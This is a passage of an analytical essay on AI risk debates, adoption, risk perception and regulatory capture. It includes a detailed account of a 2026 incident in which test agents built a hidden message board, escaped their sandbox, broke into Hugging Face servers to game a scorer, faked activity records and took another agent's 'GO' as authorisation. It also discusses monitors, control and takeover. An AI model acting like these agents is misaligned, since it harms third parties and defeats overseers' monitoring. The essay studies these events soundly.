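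Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty there is mostly about how events will unfold. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too weak a basis for restricting people's freedom.

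The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The project also points to early 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases and others replied that very bad outcomes are usually unlikely. Governments that waited for proof acted too late. The project admits that many scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. But being very unsure whether something is dangerous is not a reason to act as if it were safe.

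A more promising reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people might get warnings first. If AI improves steadily, some systems might try to take over while they are still too weak to succeed, and people could learn from their failures. The first competent attempt would then be much less of a surprise. But an AI that could judge its own chances might wait until they were good. So the reply depends on at least some systems being reckless enough to reveal the problem early, which is possible but shouldn't be relied on.

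### Use that outruns institutions

A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire specialists to connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors. ChatGPT required none of this. The AI Futures Project cites figures from 2024 and 2025 on how widely AI is used. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. Alexander and his colleagues conclude that the least cautious adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones.

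These surveys count users and don't measure how much depends on the answers. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people still make the high-stakes decisions. They also point out that few working hours involve AI. Alexander and his colleagues think hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They say one chatbot session would be enough to produce a tariff policy, and several popular models did recommend a formula like the one behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs. The government denied having used AI.

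People often use chatbots at work against company policy. Their employers then don't know which decisions AI influenced, and nobody collects the mistakes. Whether adoption is deep or shallow, millions of people can use a system this way while the institutions responsible for safety learn almost nothing from it.

The two camps also disagree about whether AI will keep learning physical tasks as slowly as it learned to drive. The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It infers that AI was slow because it needed so much data, and sees no reason why future systems should need as much.

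Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for knowledge that requires experiments on people, such as whether a drug works. An AI that learns more efficiently might need fewer trials, but it would still have to wait five years to find out whether patients survive that long. This limit protects patients waiting for new drugs, but it does much less to protect the clients of a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a brief.

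### Losing influence without an accident

Adoption could also be harmful even if the AI systems work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A person who buys a coffee usually has the money because somebody needs her work. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that the dependence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

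People could lose influence over companies and governments without any AI plotting against them. If AI gradually became better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. As wages fell as a share of income, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would come to live on taxes from AI profits, much as some governments live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Automated police and armies would have no members who might refuse an order.

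In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in how society uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

A government could step in, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. They would rely more on politics just as their political influence was weakening. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough, since each step could be exactly what some company or government intended.

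In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the trend worse but none that slows it. People who are losing jobs and influence are likely to organise. Their expectations can also change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He expects reversals, divergence between countries and perhaps major social conflict.

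This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed without resistance, but less of a reason to feel safe. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate that people might notice and resist, and reply that companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. AI surveillance could also let governments stop protests before they grow. If so, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people. A major social conflict over AI would also itself be a serious harm.

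Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise that AI will replace nearly all labour. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with some of their critics, they predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and that a lot of work will remain in controlling AI and deciding how to use it. If they are right, economies will still need people, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe may not get far. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest for anyone who does expect AI to replace nearly all labour, however slowly.

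### Why acceptance is weak evidence of safety

People could grow comfortable with AI without any of these problems going away. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have studied what makes people accept a technology's risks, and safety is only one factor.

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from past behaviour how much risk people will accept. He believed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, an idea close to the modern case for iterative deployment. He compared national accident records with estimates of what people gained from activities such as driving, flying and using electric power, and miners' accident rates with their wages. His best-known finding was that people seemed willing to accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they chose than from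 those they didn't.

That number is much less reliable than it looks. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and found that his curve for involuntary risks had only four points. One was natural hazards, which have no obvious benefit, so its position on the benefit scale was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them. Starr's method of valuing benefits also mattered. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

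Accident records reflect the risks people ran, which may be very different from the risks they thought they were running. Someone may live with a danger because she has never heard of it or has no alternative.

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. Some judged the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and others judged the risks. All of them then considered whether each current level of risk was acceptable, and rated the risks on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new or deadly they were. Participants generally considered the current risks too high. This is a problem for Starr's method because it suggests that people can live with a risk for years without finding it acceptable.

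The ratings mostly reflected dread and unfamiliarity. People felt the most dread about risks that seemed catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity was greatest for new risks with delayed effects that people thought science didn't fully understand. The psychologist Paul Slovic's later work, including a 1987 article, found a similar pattern. According to *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), dread in that work also included a lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits.

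Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with about 80 Americans. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years, though dread now had more influence. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, even though car crashes kill and injure many more people each year.

None of these studies was about AI, but they show that people's acceptance of a technology doesn't always reflect how safe it is. Years of use make a technology less new and may make it less frightening, even if no engineer has improved it. A fairly safe technology can also remain frightening. Growing public comfort with AI would therefore be poor evidence that developers had fixed its faults.

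Experts can also become too comfortable. NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, which the design wasn't meant to allow. But those shuttles had come home safely, so the engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals worse, but managers decided to launch anyway.

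The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. The people involved in the Challenger launch followed NASA's procedures, which led them to treat each successful flight as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Vaughan didn't think they were mostly reckless or breaking rules.

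The shuttle programme had the repeated use and small warnings that gradual adoption is supposed to provide, but its managers came to accept the warnings as normal. An AI company could make the same mistake with an agent that keeps exceeding its permissions without hurting anyone. A sensible precaution is to decide beforehand which warnings should stop the work and to give someone outside the project the authority to stop it.

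### Safer uses, more harm

Even if people learn the right lessons, total harm can rise, because a safer technology may be used much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk per use falls by 20% each time total use to date doubles, and that yearly use and total use to date both double every year. Each year's harm is then 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times the previous year's.

| Year | Yearly use | Risk per use | Yearly harm |
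|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.51 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.41 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 10.5 |

If the technology started with a million uses and 100 accidents a year, it would have 32 million uses and about 1,050 accidents in year five. The risk per use would have fallen by two-thirds, so a developer could truthfully advertise a great improvement in safety even though there were about ten times as many accidents.

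For yearly harm to stay level, the risk per use would have to halve each time use doubled. Slower growth wouldn't change this requirement, as long as yearly and cumulative use grew at the same rate, but would only delay the increase in harm. Harm would start to fall once yearly use levelled off, because people would keep gaining experience while yearly exposure to the risk stayed the same.

The technology may still be worth using despite the additional harm. If each use is as valuable as before, the benefits have grown 32-fold, much faster than the harm. But the harm may fall on people other than those who benefit, and a law based only on the risk per use would not account for the growing number of victims.

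The illustration also assumes that people learn something from every round of use. Learning fails if there are no small warnings, because a safe system then has the same accident-free record as one that hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails. It also fails if people detect harm too slowly. If a harm took five years to notice, yearly use in this example would have grown 32-fold before anyone began to fix the problem. Gradual disempowerment could be this slow to notice, since people might be prosperous for most of the time they were losing influence. And if the first serious failure is irreversible, even detecting it immediately won't undo it.

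### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor and a co-author of *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. A joint statement published in Asterisk that November lists eleven points on which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the three *AI 2027* authors that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By this they mean AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work alone at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they don't expect this because they think developers can build such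 a system only through a long process of real-world feedback. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

Both camps regard alignment as unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. But they disagree about how much these precautions can achieve. *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it argues that solving alignment before strong AGI arrives is extremely important.

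The statement supports the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, because people benefit from it, learn about its strengths and faults, and can use it for defence. It does not support pushing AI into everything as fast as possible.

They also support measures that don't depend on adoption. They want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems during training as well as at the end, and developers to explain why they believe their systems are safe. They want governments to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret, which they agree could be catastrophic. They also want companies to quickly publish what they know about capability trends, safety incidents and their methods of control.

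## What AI adoption and AI failures have shown so far

In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using it every week. But in a US Census Bureau survey a month later, only about 18% of American firms reported using AI. By July 2026 the share was about 22% on the same question.

The two figures measure very different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week is a weekly user. A firm counts as using AI whether one clerk drafts letters with it or the whole business depends on it. A manager whose staff quietly use chatbots may answer that the firm does not use AI.

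### Access, use and dependence

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can have access to AI long before they change their habits enough to use it much. Dependence goes further than use. A firm depends on AI if it acts on the output without checking it, or if it would struggle to do the work without the system.

Dependence matters most for safety. A wrong answer does little damage if nobody relies on it, and people can easily switch off a system they don't need. Neither ChatGPT's user count nor the Census figure measures dependence, but the Census figure suggests that AI is spreading through firms at the slow pace Narayanan and Kapoor expected. It rose by about half a percentage point a month. If it kept rising at that rate, which is unlikely, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031.

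A few organisations can depend on AI heavily while most hardly use it. For example, three researchers investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they had over a thousand extremely long records of what individual agents did. They had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their use of AI makes no difference to a national adoption figure, but much of what the public knows about this failure depends on it.

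### Concern as use rose

OpenAI hoped that people would get used to AI by using it. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, 37% were more concerned. That rose to 52% in the summer of 2023. In June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Other Pew surveys found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2025.

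Gallup and Bentley University found a different trend when they instead asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who chose more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. These results don't contradict each other, because people can feel uneasy about AI's growing role in daily life and still think its effects so far have been mixed. In another Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

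All these surveys came before the incidents of July 2026. They also can't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind, because they didn't follow the same people over time. At most, they show that concern doesn't reliably fall as use rises.

News and warnings from insiders can also change opinions. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that few commentators questioned such claims and that society has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

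### A fault that users found

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Users posted examples within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release.

OpenAI explained the following week that its usual tests had gone well and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, and it released the new version.

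This is roughly how gradual adoption is supposed to work. Users quickly noticed something the tests had missed, and the developer could undo its mistake because it ran the model on its own computers. If the model had been open-weight, people who had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

Users had also helped to cause the fault, though. OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw the update, but a model that flattered people slightly more subtly might have got the good ratings without the complaints.

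### A failure that began in testing

The Hugging Face incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to prevent contact with other agents or the open internet.

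OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They discovered they could leave notes for one another in a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before.

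Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had reached the internet through flaws in the software service, and used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

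The agents did all this for a test score. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

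Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. Others hesitated and then went along. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

### How long OpenAI took to understand it

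Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The main ones, listed below, come from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but its importance wasn't apparent to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
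| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the software service fail | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, closed the routes they knew of, and restarted security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity in the same service | OpenAI began stopping the test and investigated |

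Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the main attack began and nearly eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents getting around their restrictions.

The attempted repair in early July shows why learning from such a failure can be hard. OpenAI closed specific security holes and rebuilt the software service, which incidentally erased the message board. But it had trained some of the models while the board existed. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents found another way to leave messages and started a new board.

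Training had also rewarded other kinds of cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Engineers could repair the software service in a couple of days, but the repair did not change what the models had already learned.

OpenAI used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models during training. These monitors might have caught the problem, but OpenAI didn't run them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that giving the models the same instructions and software as in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI got these results after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate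 how well these measures would work in the next incident.

If the results are right, they partly support gradual adoption, because OpenAI already used these protections in products that millions of people rely on. But experience with those products didn't protect Hugging Face, because the protections weren't running in the laboratory.

### The pauses, and who checked the story

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with the family of models mainly responsible. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model, which it had never intended to release, and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and restarted two days later.

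OpenAI says that this caused significant costs and delays. It also changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule settles in advance which warnings should stop work, but OpenAI still relies on its own staff to follow it.

Outsiders could check only part of what happened. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response were outside their remit, so the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That account has some credibility because it embarrasses the company, but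 OpenAI still chose what to disclose.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say the text indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, in some drafting judgement calls, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

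### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2026, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their 2025 essay hadn't paid enough attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they underplayed what researchers call jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. A model can be unreliable at ordinary office work and still be very good at breaking into computers. As a result, they say, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

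The admission about companies weakens their original argument the most, because that argument relied on organisations to extend trust gradually. OpenAI knows more about AI than almost any hospital or bank, yet it let hundreds of agents share a vulnerable service and did not use its best monitoring. If such a company neglects basic precautions, it is hard to be confident that less expert adopters will take them.

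Narayanan and Kapoor don't think their whole framework has failed. They say OpenAI could have prevented the incident with known methods of AI control, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model. They had earlier written that control didn't seem particularly hard, but they now call it an unsolved problem. They think it can keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, build usable tools and reorganise so that people use those tools. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

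They still think that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. This view fits the security failures well but the early July repair less well, since the models soon went on to repeat behaviour they had picked up in training. Better controls might have contained the agents but wouldn't have removed their tendency to cheat. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

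### An early warning or the last one

Narayanan and Kapoor say the incidents support their main prediction about safety, that failures will become visible before they do serious harm. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely, and Narayanan and Kapoor give safety advocates some of the credit. They consider whether companies will really change an open question and a test of their framework.

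Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the events, draws a darker conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Many people in computer security think instead that OpenAI was simply negligent, and some critics suspect AI companies of using the alarm for lobbying.

Cotra and the other investigators found some evidence for the worry that the next failure could be harder to see. Agents did a lot of research into how to fake or delete the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small in scale. But OpenAI says that the models were very explicit about these attempts in their written reasoning, which made the deception easy to recognise once somebody looked. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism would be much less justified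 if future models learned to plan without writing their plans down, as many safety researchers expect.

It is also unclear how much the agents' limitations kept the harm small. They got administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and later to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could presumably have done much worse. OpenAI's staff didn't stop the attack either. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the decisive alert, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then.

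Even so, the incident was better than a first failure that nobody survives. Advocates of gradual adoption had hoped that some systems would act recklessly enough to reveal a problem early, and these did. The incident led to an investigation, new safeguards and a halt in training. But the early warning came from a laboratory test and a victim's announcement, not from the public's gradual experience with a product.

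### Two predictions about human limits

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that chance plays a large part in both tasks and that people are already close to the best possible performance.

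*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that events will prove these predictions wrong. It disagrees less with their economic argument, saying that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, gives some evidence on the first prediction. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the startup Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. AI has improved since then, so a higher placing wouldn't be surprising. But even a win wouldn't quite refute the prediction, because the Cup mainly ranks individual entrants and its questions aren't all geopolitical. Software can also update its forecasts at any hour, while most human entrants forecast in their spare time.

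A fair test would compare an AI system with a trained team on a large number of geopolitical questions, and let the team use simple software. Narayanan and Kapoor also said they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence about probabilities. That uncertainty would make a narrow AI win easier to dispute than a large one.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which AI was more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers changed people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 5.9 points more than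 that. In a separate experiment on giving real money to charity, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers.

This isn't quite what Narayanan and Kapoor said AI couldn't do. People lose nothing by changing an opinion, and many are happy to give to charity. The conversations also took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. The objection about low stakes isn't an excuse invented after the fact, because Narayanan and Kapoor raised it in 2025 about an earlier experiment, in which a model tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus. In a real test, a model might try to persuade people to hand over their savings or passwords, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that.

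The result does undermine the reason for the prediction. If skilled people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI system shouldn't have beaten professionals by so much, even in text. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that advanced AI would be easier to control if superhuman persuasion turned out to be an unfounded concern. The self-interest condition may not matter much for control, because an employee whom an AI system persuades to give it more access probably won't think he is acting against his own interests.

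## The case that safety talk protects the leading firms

The charge that safety talk protects incumbent firms rests on an older economic theory about why governments regulate industries. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulation they get, which is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Firms want it because a government can force other people to obey, which even the largest company can't do.

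Quotas on imported oil cost the United States about $5 billion a year, and Stigler reckoned that the American oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that the industry had sought quotas instead because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer the money attracted. So an industry with enough political power will usually try to control who can enter it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, hadn't allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew immensely, even though more than 5,000 applicants a year were still seeking certificates.

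Stigler's article has become almost synonymous with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Fifty years after it appeared, an assessment in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

Stigler described a limit that matters for AI, which is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Stigler would therefore expect lawmakers to exempt small AI developers from a safety law, and such an exemption alone doesn't show that the law serves the public.

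### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle went to work for the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed costly rules for businesses. He was surprised that companies didn't always oppose these rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol, and their legal competitors are shut on Sundays. The regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought that the most successful attempts to profit from regulation are tied to a widespread public concern in this way. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

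The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation, who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons while bootleggers profited from them. The leading AI firms would then be the bootleggers. The comparison doesn't require anyone to be lying, because Yandle's Baptists are sincere. It fits AI imperfectly, since people at a firm like Anthropic could be in both groups at once.

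The theory also doesn't show whether closing the bars is a good idea. If Sunday drinking were ruining lives, the bootleggers' support for the law wouldn't justify opening the bars, but it would be a reason to check whether some other law could reduce drinking without making bootleggers rich.

### How a safety rule could favour large firms

The simplest way safety rules can protect leading firms is through fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on audits, tests and reports. Lawmakers then consider exempting firms with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

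| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent, no exemption | Share of revenue spent, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the law might well put the smallest firm out of business while barely affecting the largest. The exemption solves that problem but creates a smaller one at the revenue threshold. A firm with $499 million in revenue would have to pay $5 million a year once it earned another million, so it might put off growing or sell itself to a larger company. If it crossed the threshold, it would pay 1% of its revenue, which is 100 times the share the biggest firm would pay. That is still unlikely to stop a serious challenger, which probably spends far more on computing.

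Safety rules can protect leading firms even when the rules are worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman, who otherwise defends much of Stigler's theory, makes this point about American drug testing, whose costs established companies can bear much more easily than small innovators can.

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date because the frontier moves so fast. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many more in a few years, including models from small firms that may not be able to comply. Ball would rather regulate the frontier firms themselves, including all their models and internal practices.

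A licence can do more for an incumbent than a fixed cost, because it allows a regulator to delay or refuse a rival. In August 2026 Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans get their driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap in competing with China. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Big chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but Kahn thinks the rules clearly leave the public better off.

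The restaurant comparison is only a partial answer to Stigler's point about the airlines. A restaurant can open if its kitchen meets the standard, however many restaurants there already are. A new airline needed a "certificate of convenience and necessity", so the board could turn it away on the grounds that the public didn't need another one. A licence for AI models would be more like the restaurant permit if the government published its tests and had to approve any model that passed, and more like the airline certificate if officials could decide case by case. Even with published tests, a long wait would hurt a startup with six months of cash more than Google.

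Open-weight developers would be unable to meet some duties, however much they spent. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that frontier developers might provide, but observes that a developer often can't do this once other people are running the model on their own machines. The developer also can't guarantee that the model's other safeguards will stay in place. A law that required every developer to monitor use and maintain safeguards would in effect prohibit open-weight models.

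The law might still be justified. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Defenders say this helps security researchers, but Flick thinks the harm outweighs that benefit. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but added that this could change. A monitoring duty could be a sincere response to a real danger and still eliminate the leading firms' cheapest competitors.

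Safety talk could also help incumbents if, as critics say, talk of future catastrophe distracts lawmakers from what AI firms are doing now to privacy, jobs and civil rights. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts about industry influence, 15 of whom mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers take up. One of the experts' main worries was regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. Such distraction is plausible, but lawmakers can pass a privacy law and a safety law in the same year. To support the charge, critics would need cases in which lawmakers dropped or neglected a present harm because they were busy with a future one.

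The experts' other main worries were that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears.

### Critics with incompatible remedies

People who accuse AI firms of capture belong to at least three political camps, and they would do very different things about it.

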